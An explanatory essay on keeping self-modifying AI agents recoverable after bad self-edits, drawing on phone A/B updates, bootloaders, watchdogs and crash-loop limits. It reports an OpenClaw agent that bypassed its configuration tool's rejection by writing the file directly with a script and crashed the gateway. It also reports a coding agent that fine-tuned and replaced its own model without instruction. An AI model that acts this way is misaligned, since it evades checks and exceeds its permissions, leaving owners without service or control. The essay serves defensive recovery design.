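# Keeping self-modifying AI agents recoverable after a failed update

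## How an agent can disable itself with its own update

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. When the text it produces includes a request to run a command or change a file, ordinary software carries out the request and adds the result to the text the model reads next. Some agents can use these tools to change the software they run on. A bad edit to that software can stop the agent, and there may then be nothing left running that could fix the edit.

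Makers of phones, embedded devices and spacecraft have faced a similar problem for decades, since a failed software update can leave a device unable to take another one. They handle it with second copies of the software, independent timers, automatic return to the old version, and recovery modes. It is less clear how much of this carries over to AI agents. A manufacturer has usually tested a phone update on many other phones before releasing it, while an agent's edit to itself may be five minutes old and exist on only one machine.

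### What an agent can change about itself

An agent's model consists of weights, which are numbers set during training that determine what text the model produces from a given input. The harness is the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores its memory. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, divide the harness into four parts. The first assembles what the model sees at each turn (instructions, history, notes). The second controls the loop, setting how many turns to allow, when to plan and when to hand work to a second agent. The third turns the model's output into shell commands or file edits. The fourth runs tests before the agent stops and sends failures back for repair. All four are editable code, and a production harness contains tens of thousands of lines.

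Self-modification is a lasting change that an agent makes to its own harness, prompts, configuration, memory or weights. This includes a note that the model will read again next week, but not a plan that it writes down during a task and then drops. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar definition, in which an agent is self-evolving when its own experience updates stored state that changes its later behaviour.

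Harness code is the most ambitious target. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that rewrites the source code of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant used through chat services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The system collects conversations that went badly and passes them to a coding agent, which looks for the cause in OpenClaw's code and edits the code to fix it. In the published trial, OpenClaw kept returning half-answers on four office tasks. The coding agent traced this to the way the harness handled tool results, and its fix added 177 lines and removed one across three files. The mean score on the four tasks rose from 0.25 to 0.61 out of 1. The edit was tested on the same four tasks it was based on, so the result is better evidence that an agent's harness can keep running after such a rewrite than that the rewrite improved OpenClaw in general.

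Prompts are easier to edit because they are plain text. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an agent that has failed at something writes a new rule for its own operating instructions, and a separate program decides whether to keep the rule.

Configuration means the settings that the harness reads when it starts, such as which model to call, which chat accounts to connect, and who may send messages. OpenClaw gives its agents a tool for changing some of these settings. According to a security advisory in the OSV vulnerability database (2026), the tool now accepts only a narrow set of changes to prompt settings, model settings, and the rules for when someone must mention the agent to get an answer in a group.

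The standard example for memory is Hermes Agent, from Nous Research. It chooses what to remember between sessions and writes its own "skills", which are reusable instructions for tasks it has done before.

Most agents can't access their own weights because the big commercial providers keep them on company servers. But in Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a coding agent doing routine maintenance fine-tuned and replaced the model behind future copies of itself without being instructed to.

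This extends beyond research prototypes. Frontier coding agents now generate parts of their own harness code and configuration, according to *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026).

### Fate-sharing

An agent that breaks its own harness may lose the tools it needs to repair it, whereas a programmer who breaks a program still has an editor and a terminal. The harness runs the agent's editor, and the agent can read error messages only if the harness puts them into the model's input. In Shah and Kathrotia's scheme, even the routine that catches failed tests and sends them back for repair is one of the four parts open to editing.

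An agent that edits its own program also relies on that program to make repairs, so one faulty edit can disable both the agent and its ability to repair itself. Krentsel, Ratnasamy and colleagues (2026) call this fate-sharing in *Exo*, which presents a runtime where the agent does not have the final say over new versions. They also warn that an edit can erase the agent's history and memory. The agent might still run, but without a record of what it tried and what went wrong.

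*I Broke the Gateway (Twice)*, a blog post in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, shows with a real case how small the fault can be. The gateway is OpenClaw's long-running central program, which connects the chat services to the agents. The agent's owner, writing on Telegram, asked it to send a link to someone in a WhatsApp group. By default, OpenClaw stops a session on one chat service from sending on another. After four failed attempts, the agent found a setting in OpenClaw's help pages that would lift the restriction, and tried to add it with the configuration tool. The tool rejected the change as invalid twice, so the agent used a Python script to write the setting directly into the configuration file, then restarted the gateway.

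The setting was under a heading that has no such field. OpenClaw's *Configuration* states that the gateway does not start when its configuration file contains an unknown field.

After that restart, the fix is to delete eleven lines. The owner could describe it in one sentence, and the model, whose weights the edit never touched, could carry it out in seconds. But the owner's message has to go from Telegram through the gateway, and the gateway is down. No process is running to pick up the message, build a prompt from it, or apply an edit the model produces.

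The owner found the crash in the system log and ran OpenClaw's repair command, which removed the bad field. The gateway ran for about three seconds, then crashed with the same error because the field was back. According to the post, a session that was still running had kept the old settings and written them back to the file. The owner then stopped the gateway completely, deleted the eleven lines in a text editor, and started it again. Once the agent was running, it looked up where the setting belonged (at the top level of the file) and added it with the proper tool. The WhatsApp message then went through.

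The post also discusses at length why the agent behaved as it did. That part deserves less weight than the error messages and the deleted lines, because a model's explanation of its own conduct is poor evidence of the cause.

Two days earlier, the same agent had edited OpenClaw's program files while working on a different bug, and every agent on the installation went down. Fate-sharing therefore extends to all agents on the same harness, so a second agent running there can't serve as a rescuer.

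### Four kinds of failure

A bad edit can leave an agent in quite different conditions, and a mechanism that deals with one may do nothing for another. Four need separate treatment:

1. The agent does not start.
2. The agent starts but cannot act.
3. The agent acts but does worse than before.
4. The agent works, but its operators can no longer reach it.

OpenClaw advises its users on three problems that can follow an update: the gateway is down, calls to the model fail with error 401 (the provider does not accept the agent's credentials), or chat channels are empty.

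Failure to start is the simplest failure and the easiest to notice, because the agent's process isn't running. The bad configuration file above can cause it, and so can broken code. Shah and Kathrotia warn that when a model rewrites whole files of a harness, the result is prone to syntax errors and to failed imports, where one file imports something that another no longer provides.

A failed update is harder to notice when the agent still starts but cannot act. For example, an edit might overwrite the key the agent uses to call its model. The harness still loads and the process runs, so a monitor that only checks whether the process is alive detects no problem. However, every request fails when the agent calls the model. A hung agent is also running but unable to act. Krentsel and colleagues point out that recovering from a hang requires something with independent authority to stop the agent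 and start a fallback.

An update that makes the agent perform worse is even harder to detect, because every part still works. Tayebati and colleagues have the best data on this. Their gate tests each proposed rule by applying it in replays of up to three old sessions that failed and up to two in which something went well. It rejects the rule if any measured score drops by 0.05 or more on a scale from 0 to 1. Over 16 runs with four models, the gate rejected 383 rules based on these replays. Of those, 211 (55%) had fixed the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work, so an agent that checked only whether the failure was fixed would have kept them.

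The 55% is a share of rejected rules, not of self-edits in general. Some of the 211 may also be noise, since agents vary from run to run and five replays are not many. But the pattern fits what others have found. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which an optimiser edited every module of a harness at once, and the result did worse than the original harness on fresh terminal tasks. They also give an example of how two edits that are each sensible alone can cause this. A new filter shortens the output of commands and cuts the error trace that a new check needs to read.

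The unreachable agent gets less attention than the other three cases, but it may be the most awkward. OpenClaw's configuration file can hold a list of the phone numbers from which the agent accepts WhatsApp messages. If an agent tidies this list and gets one digit of its owner's number wrong, the file is still valid, the gateway starts, the model responds, and scheduled jobs run on time. A health check that the agent runs on itself would pass. The owner knows something is wrong but has lost the usual way to tell the agent.

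### What a recovery path has to do

A recovery path is everything needed to return a broken agent to working order without that agent's help. It must keep a working version, detect failure, switch back to that version, and survive the update itself.

An agent has to save a working version before it makes an edit, because the edited version may not contain the information needed to undo the change. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a timeout setting. If an agent changes the value from 30 seconds to 60, the file then contains only the 60, and the agent can't recover the 30 from it unless someone or something recorded the old value first. Sah and colleagues also asked a model to make 600 changes to a simulated harness and supply a procedure for undoing each one. Of the 478 changes that did what they were meant to do, 197 (about two in five) came with an undo procedure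 that failed when tried from a range of starting states.

That figure partly reflects the limited set of undo operations the model had. A reference program could reverse only 48 of the 197 changes with the same set, but 191 with a larger one. Most of the changes were therefore reversible in principle, but the model lacked the operations needed to reverse them. Even so, an operator can't assume that an agent able to improve its harness can also restore it. Restoring a complete copy of the old version requires less of the agent than writing a custom undo procedure, at least for the parts that a copy can capture.

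MOSS illustrates the other three jobs. It runs OpenClaw inside a container, a sealed package that holds a program and everything it needs. Once the user approves a new version, a supervising program outside the container stops the old version, starts the new one, and checks it every five seconds for up to 90 seconds. If the new version passes three checks in a row, the supervisor confirms it. Otherwise, the supervisor restores the last-known-good version, the most recent one recorded as passing. It looks up that version in a separate record rather than in the request that started the update, so an outdated request cannot cause it to loop.

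The supervisor has to run outside the agent because, as Cai and colleagues note, a process cannot start a new container after it exits. If the update logic ran inside the old version, it would stop just when the new version needed monitoring.

In the OpenClaw case, the owner did all four jobs by hand, without any machinery of this kind. The first rescue failed because a leftover part of the broken system overwrote the repair after the repair command had worked. Whatever holds the good version must therefore keep working through the update and also be protected from changes by the bad version.

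Tayebati and colleagues assume an agent that does not try to bypass their gate or tamper with its scores. The discussion below also puts accidental breakage first, and considers uncooperative agents where the evidence requires it. The two can overlap. The OpenClaw agent was only trying to deliver a link, but it still bypassed the check that would have kept the gateway running.

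## Two installed copies and a trial start: A/B updates

A phone that overwrites its operating system in place has nothing to go back to if the new version is faulty. Google's Pixel phones have avoided this since October 2016, according to Android's *Frequently asked questions*, by installing the new version beside the old one. The phone's storage has two sets of partitions (separate regions of the disk), called slots A and B, and each slot can hold a complete system. The phone runs from one slot while an updater installs the new version in the other. The phone then makes a trial start from the new slot and returns to the old one if the trial fails.

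### One update, step by step

The bootloader is the small program that runs first when a phone powers up, and it loads the operating system. It chooses between the slots by reading three attributes, which Android's *A/B (seamless) system updates* defines roughly as follows:

- Active: the bootloader will try this slot at the next start. Only one slot is active at a time.
- Bootable: the slot holds a complete system that the phone can start from.
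- Successful: the system in the slot has started and passed its checks, so it should be able to run and to update itself. This counts only if the slot is also bootable.

Suppose the phone is running from slot A, and slot B still holds the previous version. Before writing anything, the updater, a background program named update_engine, marks A successful and B unbootable. B will contain a mixture of two versions during the update, and the phone must not start from it if power fails halfway. Android marks A successful even if its screen interface keeps crashing, because a system that can still fetch updates can fetch one that fixes the crash.

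Next, the updater downloads a list of operations and carries them out in order. One operation might unpack data and write it to B. Another might read a block from A, patch it and write the result to B. The updater saves its progress so it can resume after an interruption, according to Google's *Chrome OS Update Process*. After writing, it reads the partitions back and checks that their hash, a short fingerprint computed from the data, matches the expected value. An update can also include a program from the new version, which the old version then runs. An error from that program cancels the update. The owner can use the phone throughout, and a failure at any of these steps leaves A unchanged.

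The updater then marks B active. B is bootable but not yet marked successful, so the next start is a trial. When the phone restarts, the bootloader starts B, and a program named update_verifier checks the updated parts of the disk for corruption. If they are intact, it marks B successful and the update is complete.

If B crashes before that point, the phone restarts and the bootloader tries again. Under Android's *Implement A/B updates*, the bootloader counts the attempts left for each slot, starting from a number its developer chooses. If B has no attempts left and still isn't marked successful, the bootloader marks it unbootable and makes A active again.

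The table shows one successful and one failed update on a phone whose bootloader allows three attempts and subtracts one from the remaining count just before each. A dash means the value has no effect at that point.

| Point in the update | Running | A active | A bootable | A successful | B active | B bootable | B successful | Attempts left for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | A | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | – |
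| Updater is writing to B | A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | – | – |
| B complete, restart pending | A | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Good update: B starts | B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Good update: B passes its checks | B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | – |
| Failed update: B crashes once | none | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| Failed update: B crashes again | none | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 1 |
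| Failed update: B crashes a third time | none | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0 |
| Failed update: bootloader gives up on B | A | yes | yes | yes | no | no | – | – |

### Why the bootloader must not depend on either slot

The old version's updater selects the next copy to try by marking B active. The new version confirms that it works by setting a success mark. The bootloader counts the attempts and stops trying B if the mark is still missing when they run out. It doesn't rely on a failure report, because a system that cannot start cannot send one.

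However, the success mark shows only that the new version passed the check. Because update_verifier looks for corrupted storage, a new version with an intact disk but a badly broken screen interface could still pass.

The updater overwrites the two slots in turn, so the code that counts attempts has to be stored outside both. If it were in B, a bad update to B could break it, and if it were in A, the next update could. MCUboot, an open-source bootloader for small devices, has its own area of flash memory, and the device can erase any other area without affecting the bootloader, according to MCUboot's *Bootloader*.

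The record of the attributes needs the same protection. U-Boot, a bootloader common on embedded Linux devices, reads this record from a separate partition. U-Boot's *Android A/B updates* describes an optional backup of the record, which leaves one valid copy if the power fails while the device is writing the other.

Phone makers can also keep A and B copies of the bootloader. Some earlier code then has to choose between them. The code that makes the first choice can't be part of the update, however many stages have spares.

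### Snapshots in place of a second copy

Two full slots take up a lot of storage. The first Pixel needed only 320 MiB more, or 2% of a 16 GiB device, because Google had taken precompiled app code out of the main system partition, where it filled about half the space. On a 4 GiB device, the same 320 MiB would be about 8%, and Android advises against A/B updates on devices of that size.

Newer phones use Virtual A/B, which keeps two real copies only of the partitions that the bootloader uses. For the other partitions, the updater leaves the old system in place and writes the changes to a separate store called a snapshot, mostly in the space that normally holds the owner's apps and files. During the trial start, a background program supplies the new system with changed blocks from the snapshot and unchanged blocks from the old system. Because the old system is still complete, the phone can abandon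 the update by ignoring the snapshot.

Android's *Virtual A/B overview* compares the storage needed for a Pixel system update, assuming that the new system is as large as the old one:

| Method | Permanent system storage | Extra space during the update | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite in place | 4.5 GB | 1.4 GB | 5.9 GB |
| Two full slots | 9 GB | none | 9 GB |
| Virtual A/B | 4.5 GB | 3.8 GB | 8.3 GB |
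| Virtual A/B with compression | 4.5 GB | 2.1 GB | 6.6 GB |

Once the new version has started successfully, the phone merges the snapshot into the old system's partitions and frees the extra space. Android's *Implement Virtual A/B* reports that, on a Pixel 8 Pro with the default compression, the merge took 98.6 seconds for an update containing only the differences between two versions and 82.2 seconds for a full update.

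The merge destroys the old version. Switching back to the old slot is safe until the merge begins. While it is running, the partitions contain a mixture of both versions, so the phone must refuse any command to change slots. If the phone loses power, it resumes the merge at the next start rather than undoing it. With two full slots, the old version stays on the disk until the next update begins. Losing the old version matters less for phones, because a separate security rule already stops them from going back to an older system after the new one has started. An agent's operator has more reason to want the old version a week later, so merging is worth copying only if the operator needs to save space.

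### Trial starts on small devices

A microcontroller, the kind of chip found in a sensor or a thermostat, may have less than a megabyte of storage for its program. In MCUboot's swapping mode, the chip runs programs only from the primary slot. To try an update, MCUboot swaps the contents of the two slots and starts the new program. The program can test itself and then write a mark to flash memory to confirm that it works. If MCUboot doesn't find this mark at the next reset, it swaps the old program back.

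This gives the new version one attempt, while Android usually gives several. A power cut in the first few seconds would undo a good update, although the device could try it again later. MCUboot also lets the updater request a permanent swap. This skips the trial, so a faulty program stays in place.

Swapping wears out flash memory, which tolerates a limited number of erasures. MCUboot's older swapping method moves the program through a small scratch area, and the number of updates the device can take is roughly

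erasures the memory tolerates ÷ (program size ÷ scratch size).

With 10,000 erasures, a 150 KB program and a 4 KB scratch area, this comes to about 267 updates. That is plenty for a thermostat that gets a few updates a year, but an agent that edited itself ten times a day would use them up in about four weeks. Harnesses generally run on ordinary computers, where this limit doesn't arise, but the example shows that the designers of these schemes expected software to change much less often than such an agent would.

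U-Boot's *Boot Count Limit* describes a counter that is set to 1 when the device powers on and rises by one at each restart. If the count exceeds a limit, U-Boot runs an alternative start command, which an engineer can set to load the old version. With a limit of three, the fourth start triggers the alternative. Linux has to reset the counter to zero once it has started properly. A second setting records whether an update is on trial. U-Boot saves the count only during a trial, so ordinary restarts months later don't trigger a rollback.

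If no alternative command is defined, U-Boot stops at a prompt and waits for someone to type a command. That works for an engineer at a workbench, but it would brick a device on a remote pole.

Bootloaders run only when a device starts, so if the new version hangs during its trial, none of these schemes does anything until something else restarts the device.

### Agents that keep their earlier versions

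A harness is small enough that an agent can keep more than two copies. At about 40 bytes a line, 50,000 lines of code take up 2 MB, so the 320 MiB that the second slot used on the first Pixel would hold more than 150 copies. The libraries a harness depends on can be much larger, but versions can share the ones that haven't changed.

The rest of the scheme is easy to adapt to an agent. Each slot becomes a folder or container, the active attribute becomes a record of which version to start, and a small launcher outside the agent replaces the bootloader. The supervisor in MOSS already works much like this, and the guardian that Krentsel and colleagues built for Exo activates a new version only after a check.

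The largest test of keeping old versions comes from a research system that wasn't designed for recovery. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own Python code and stores its working versions in an archive. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. A real agent can't produce such proofs, so Zhang and colleagues tested each new version on programming tasks.

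The archive starts with one simple agent that can run shell commands and edit files. In each round, a fixed program picks a parent from the archive. A separate model reads the record of a task the parent failed and proposes one improvement. The parent then writes the improvement into a new version of its code, which attempts ten programming tasks. If the new version doesn't compile or can no longer edit code, the system discards it. Otherwise, the system adds it to the archive, after running more tests if it did well on the first ten.

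The choice of parent favours agents with high scores and few working offspring. For an agent with score α (from 0 to 1) and n working offspring, the chance of selection is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that scores 50% and has nine working offspring is therefore about as likely to be picked as one that scores 20% and has none. Any agent in the archive without a perfect score can still be picked, so the system can return to a version from many rounds ago.

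Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects. Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. The other 39 had lost the ability they needed to repair themselves. This did no harm because each agent's parent was still in the archive. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Current models write much better code, so the failure rate today is probably lower, but even a tenth of that rate would be too high for an agent with no spare copy.

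A comparison run without the archive is more informative about A/B updates because it kept only the latest version that could still edit code, which is close to what a phone does. The agent always had a working version, but its best score rose only from 20.0% to 23.0%, while the run with the archive reached 50.0%. Without the archive, an offspring that worked but was worse than its parent still replaced it, and later edits had to build on the worse version.

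In another variation, the system always built on the best-scoring agent so far and reached 39.7%. Zhang and colleagues modelled this rule on SICA, an agent that edits its entire codebase. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes how SICA promotes its best-scoring version to make the next edits. Much of the archive's benefit therefore seems to come from being able to return to a good version older than the last one. A full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, and Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only on a cheaper benchmark, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The gap between 23% and 50% is probably too large to be chance.

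The agents can't edit the code that manages the archive and picks the parents, which is kept separate from them just as a bootloader is kept outside both slots. The system also puts a strict time limit on every run, so a version that hangs can't hold up the rest.

### An agent that edits its running code

*Gödel Agent* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses the opposite design. The agent changes its code in the memory of the running process, a technique called monkey patching. It can replace a function without a restart, and the next call to that function uses the new code. This design leaves no second copy and no outside program to choose between versions. The agent can also rewrite the routine it uses to improve itself.

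Yin and colleagues ran 100 trials on a set of maths problems. Performance dropped temporarily in 92 of them, and 14 ended with a worse agent than they started with. Four stopped unexpectedly, typically after the agent had edited its own improvement routine and so could make no further edits, which is another case of fate-sharing, this time within a single process.

The figures of 4 in 100 and 39 in 80 aren't directly comparable, because Yin and colleagues counted whole trials, each with room for many edits, while Zhang and colleagues counted individual offspring. Yin and colleagues' agent also had an error handler that caught many faulty edits before they could end the trial. When a step failed, the handler dropped the remaining steps and passed the error message to the next round, where the model could try something else. Without the handler, accuracy on the same kind of problems fell from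 64.2% to 49.4%.

So an agent can repair many of its own mistakes as long as the loop that reads the error messages still works. In the four stopped trials, that loop broke. A launcher with a saved copy could have restarted the agent each time, but any changes the agent had made since the last save would have been lost.

Researchers have continued with both designs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform, and Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task.

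### What counts as a version, and how long to try it

A phone can switch cleanly because a slot contains the whole operating system and nothing writes to it between updates. Google relies on this for updates that send only the differences between two versions, which work only if the old system is bit-for-bit identical to the one Google released.

It is less clear what an agent's version includes. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists what an operator may need to restore one: the old configuration, the versions of tools and outside services, the switches that turn features on and off, the rules that direct requests to different components, and information about which memory formats the old version can read. If an operator saves only the code, a rollback can produce a combination that has never run before, such as last week's harness with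 today's settings. Memory shared by the old and new versions is even harder to restore, because going back to an earlier copy also erases what the agent has learned since.

Restarting a phone also ends every program from the old version. The OpenClaw owner's first repair failed because one old session was still running and wrote the bad setting back. Some harnesses avoid restarts on purpose. DeepSeek Harness can add a new component during a session and observe what it does, according to *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026). Tasks already under way then have to keep using component versions they are compatible with, and a rollback has to remove the new component and undo its effects. An operator who wants the simplicity of A/B updates has to either wait for the agent's current tasks to finish or abandon them before switching.

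The scheme also depends on the fault appearing during the trial. Corrupted storage and early crashes do, but a mistake in a tool that the agent uses once a month probably won't, and neither will a decline made up of many small steps. Tayebati and colleagues found that performance fell as an agent accumulated rules, even though each rule had passed its own test. Two slots are a poor defence against this, because after two slightly harmful updates both hold versions from after the decline began. An archive would still have a version from before the decline, though someone would have to work out which one it was.

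A longer trial catches more faults, but it also gives the new version more time to do things that reverting to the old code can't undo. Android therefore keeps the trial short, running its disk check before most system services start so that they can't make changes that would prevent a safe return. An agent's operator can't easily do the same, because many of the faults worth catching appear only when the agent is doing real work, and by then it may have sent messages and changed files.

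## Watchdogs and limits on repeated restarts

Engineers handle hangs with a watchdog, an independent timer or process that acts when the system stops signaling that it is running. It usually restarts the system, which fixes many hangs but not a bad update. Most systems therefore also count restarts and take stronger action after too many.

### Countdown timers

A hardware watchdog is a timer that counts down and restarts the system if it reaches zero. To prevent a restart, the software has to keep setting the timer back to its starting value, which engineers call kicking the watchdog. Watchdogs have long been used in systems that nobody can reach to restart by hand. In the discussion under betterembsw's *proper watchdog timer use* (2014), a blog post about safety-critical software, the author credits a watchdog with saving NASA's Mars Pathfinder mission.

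A watchdog can miss a hang if the code that kicks it keeps running while the main program is stuck. betterembsw's *top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010) gives the example of a watchdog that restarts the system if it isn't kicked for 250 milliseconds, and a hardware timer that triggers a kick every 200. The timer interrupts the processor, which runs a short routine to kick the watchdog and then resumes what it was doing. If the main program is in an endless loop, the interrupts still arrive and the routine still kicks the watchdog, so the kicks are evidence of little more than a working timer.

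This mistake is easy to repeat in a harness. A background thread that reports "alive" every ten seconds will keep doing so even when the thread that runs the agent is stuck. A scheduler's record that it launched a job has the same weakness, since the job may have failed a second later. A report sent at the end of the job is much better evidence.

The remedy on embedded devices is to have every task set a flag when it finishes its work. A monitor kicks the watchdog only if all the flags are set, then clears them, so one dead task is enough to cause a restart. betterembsw warns against watching only the lowest-priority task. That task runs when the others leave the processor free, so if an important task dies, the lowest-priority one gets more time and looks healthier.

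By default, the chip maker Espressif's watchdog monitors the idle task, which detects a task that hogs the processor but misses one that has stopped running. Developers can add other tasks, each of which must then report to the watchdog too. Zephyr Project's *Task Watchdog*, part of an operating system for small devices, gives each monitored task its own channel. It can also use a hardware watchdog as a fallback in case the software watchdog fails.

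A stuck program can also kick the watchdog too often, for example if the kick is inside the loop where it is stuck. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* (In Compliance) describes windowed watchdogs, which treat an early kick as an error as well as a late one. Some of these keep a running count of errors, so that a series of slightly late kicks restarts the system but a single one doesn't.

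A question-and-answer watchdog also tests whether the processor is running the right code in the right order. It sends the software a number, and the software must return the correct result of a calculation on that number within the time window. All of these designs work best when the watchdog has its own clock and a reliable power supply, since a fault in a shared clock could stop both the software and the watchdog.

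An agent's operator could copy the question-and-answer idea by putting a random number in a file and asking the agent to read it back. A correct reply requires a working harness, model connection and file tool, so the test would catch an edit that overwrote the agent's model key. By contrast, OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* lists the checks that follow an update (the version, the network port, plugins, chat channels and so on) and states that none of them calls the model. A gateway with a bad model key could therefore pass these checks.

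### How long to wait

betterembsw recommends a watchdog timeout only slightly longer than the period of the slowest task. In its example, a task that should run every 5 milliseconds would be 795 milliseconds late before a watchdog with an 800-millisecond timeout acted. Beningo's *a watchdog timer is needed in every embedded device* suggests a looser starting point of two to three times the duration of the longest expected task.

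A shorter timeout detects hangs sooner but restarts more healthy systems that happen to be slow. Some engineers dislike watchdogs for this reason. One commenter on the 2014 post never uses them, arguing that an unpredictable restart in the middle of an operation is unacceptable and that having a watchdog makes programmers careless. The author replies that a team should have one and investigate every restart it causes as a serious engineering failure. That seems right for agents too, especially because the operator needs to know which restarts followed an update.

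In OpenClaw, a separate thread watches the gateway's main thread and kills the whole process after five minutes without progress. Ordinary stalls last tens of seconds, so false alarms should be rare, but a real hang leaves the gateway unresponsive for at least five minutes. The separate thread uses a signal that the process can't catch, because a stuck main thread couldn't respond to an ordinary termination signal. Something outside the gateway then has to restart it.

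OpenClaw and Android both try to recognise pauses that aren't faults. OpenClaw doesn't kill the gateway while a developer has a debugger attached, and it restarts its five-minute timer when a laptop wakes from sleep. Android turns off its crash response while the phone has an active USB data connection, since someone is probably debugging it.

Another way to reduce the trade-off is to try the least disruptive action first. *In Compliance* describes a motor controller whose watchdog resets a stuck sensor connection after 50 milliseconds and the whole system after 500. If the first alarm is false, the controller loses only a moment's sensor data. An agent's supervisor could likewise cancel one model call first, then restart that agent's session, and restart the whole harness only if neither helps.

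### Why restarting is not enough

A restart clears a program's working memory. This fixes a task waiting for a reply that will never come, or two tasks waiting for each other. But the program then loads the same code and settings from disk, so any fault in those files comes back. For example, an OpenClaw gateway with an unknown field in its configuration file will fail every time it starts.

On most Linux computers, systemd starts, monitors and restarts background services. Its manual describes a software watchdog that kills a service if it doesn't send a keep-alive message within a set time. If the operator has enabled restarts, systemd then starts the service again, by default after a tenth of a second.

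systemd also limits how often a service can start. An older copy of the manual on Launchpad gives the default as five starts within 10 seconds. A service that crashes immediately reaches this limit in about half a second, and systemd then won't start it again, which ends the loop but doesn't fix the fault.

A restart limit can also keep blocking a service after the original fault is fixed. One OpenClaw user reported on buildwithjz that a leftover process had kept the gateway from starting properly. After the user killed it, systemd still wouldn't start the gateway because of the earlier crashes. The user had to clear the failure counter by hand, and the gateway was then ready in 12 seconds.

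Operators can make systemd wait longer after each failure. In the manual's example, the delays are 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 seconds, and they stay at 160 after that. This is a sensible way to handle a temporary network failure, but with delays of at least 10 seconds the service never reaches the default limit of five starts in 10 seconds, so systemd will keep restarting it indefinitely. An operator who wants systemd to stop eventually also has to lengthen the period over which it counts starts.

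Android's response to repeated crashes is more ambitious. Android's *Rescue Party* describes a feature, present since Android 8.0, that starts in either of two situations:

- The process that runs Android's core services restarts more than five times in five minutes.
- An app that the system keeps running permanently crashes more than five times in 30 seconds.

The phone then takes a series of steps, each clearing or resetting more than the one before. After each step, it waits to see whether the crashes stop. The last step restarts the phone in recovery mode and asks the owner to agree to a factory reset, which erases their data. Each step can add up to five minutes before the phone works again, so Android advises manufacturers not to add their own. The thresholds have varied. Corkery's *Integrate Rescue Party boot loop logic to Package Watchdog* gives the first threshold as five starts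 in 10 minutes.

Two changes to Android's code show how such a sequence can go wrong. Rescue Party counts crashes, but so does the program that starts all the others, which sends the phone to the bootloader after more than four. Rescue Party needed up to 15 restarts to finish its own steps, so the phone could go to the bootloader before trying them all. A code change in a copy of Android kept by e Foundation raised the limit to 20 for this reason. A later change, also kept by e Foundation, put it back to four, so the conflict evidently wasn't easy to settle.

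The other problem came from restarting too often. *Adding reboot throttling* (Nicoara, 2023) describes phones whose owners kept declining the factory reset. Rescue Party restarted these phones each time it detected another crash, so they never finished starting. Some could have been saved by a fix from Google's servers if they had stayed on long enough to receive it. The change makes Rescue Party wait 10 minutes after offering a factory reset before it restarts the phone or offers another reset.

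Since Android 16, Rescue Party and the code that watches for failing packages have been in the same module. Android's *Crash Recovery* explains that this lets developers send fixes for the recovery code to phones more quickly. Presumably, it also lets a bad update break the recovery code on its own.

When restarts keep failing, a supervisor can return the agent to its last-known-good version, but this helps only if the new version caused the crashes. If the agent's access token has expired, the old version will crash too, and a supervisor that keeps moving back through older versions will discard good updates without fixing anything. It makes more sense for the supervisor to roll back once, check whether the crashes stop, and call a person if they don't.

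### Crash-loop limits in agent software

OpenClaw has a crash-loop breaker, which trips after three unclean starts within five minutes. The gateway still runs and an operator can inspect it, but it does not automatically start its chat channels and other side services. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Restart recovery*, from July 2026, explains that this is meant to keep a crashing gateway from making its own problems worse. The gateway starts the channels it held back once it has been stable for long enough, and the operator can also start one by hand.

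Bernstein, a program that launches and supervises AI agents, stops restarting an agent that keeps failing. Bernstein's *Agent crash loops and the parked state* describes a limit of three restarts in any 60 seconds, not counting the first start. The delay before each restart grows by half a second, up to five seconds, so an agent that fails immediately uses all three restarts in about three seconds. At the next failure, Bernstein parks the agent, which means it publishes one event with the last error message and refuses to start the agent again until an operator tells it to.

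According to Bernstein's documentation, a persistent crash loop nearly always has a real cause, such as a missing program, a bad configuration or an expired token. More retries won't fix any of these, so parking the agent is reasonable when someone is available to investigate. If an unattended agent is parked overnight, it stays down until morning, and the parking event is useful only if something other than that agent reports it to a person.

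All these limits apply to crashes within a period of time, so they miss slow crash loops. Suppose an update makes the OpenClaw gateway crash two minutes after each start, and the gateway restarts at once. It crashes at minutes 2, 4 and 6, and these three crashes within four minutes trip the breaker. If it instead crashes six minutes after each start, no five-minute period contains more than one crash, so the gateway could crash 240 times a day without tripping the breaker.

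In general, if a limit requires k crashes within a window of length W, evenly spaced crashes trigger it only when the gap between them is at most

W ÷ (k − 1).

The table applies this to the four limits. The gap includes the time taken to restart.

| Limit | Crashes or starts needed | Window | Longest gap that triggers it | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| systemd, older default | 6 | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | Refuses further starts |
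| Bernstein | 4 | 60 seconds | about 20 seconds | Parks the agent for an operator |
| Rescue Party, core services | 6 | 5 minutes | 1 minute | Begins a series of stronger steps |
| OpenClaw | 3 | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | Holds back chat channels and other side services |

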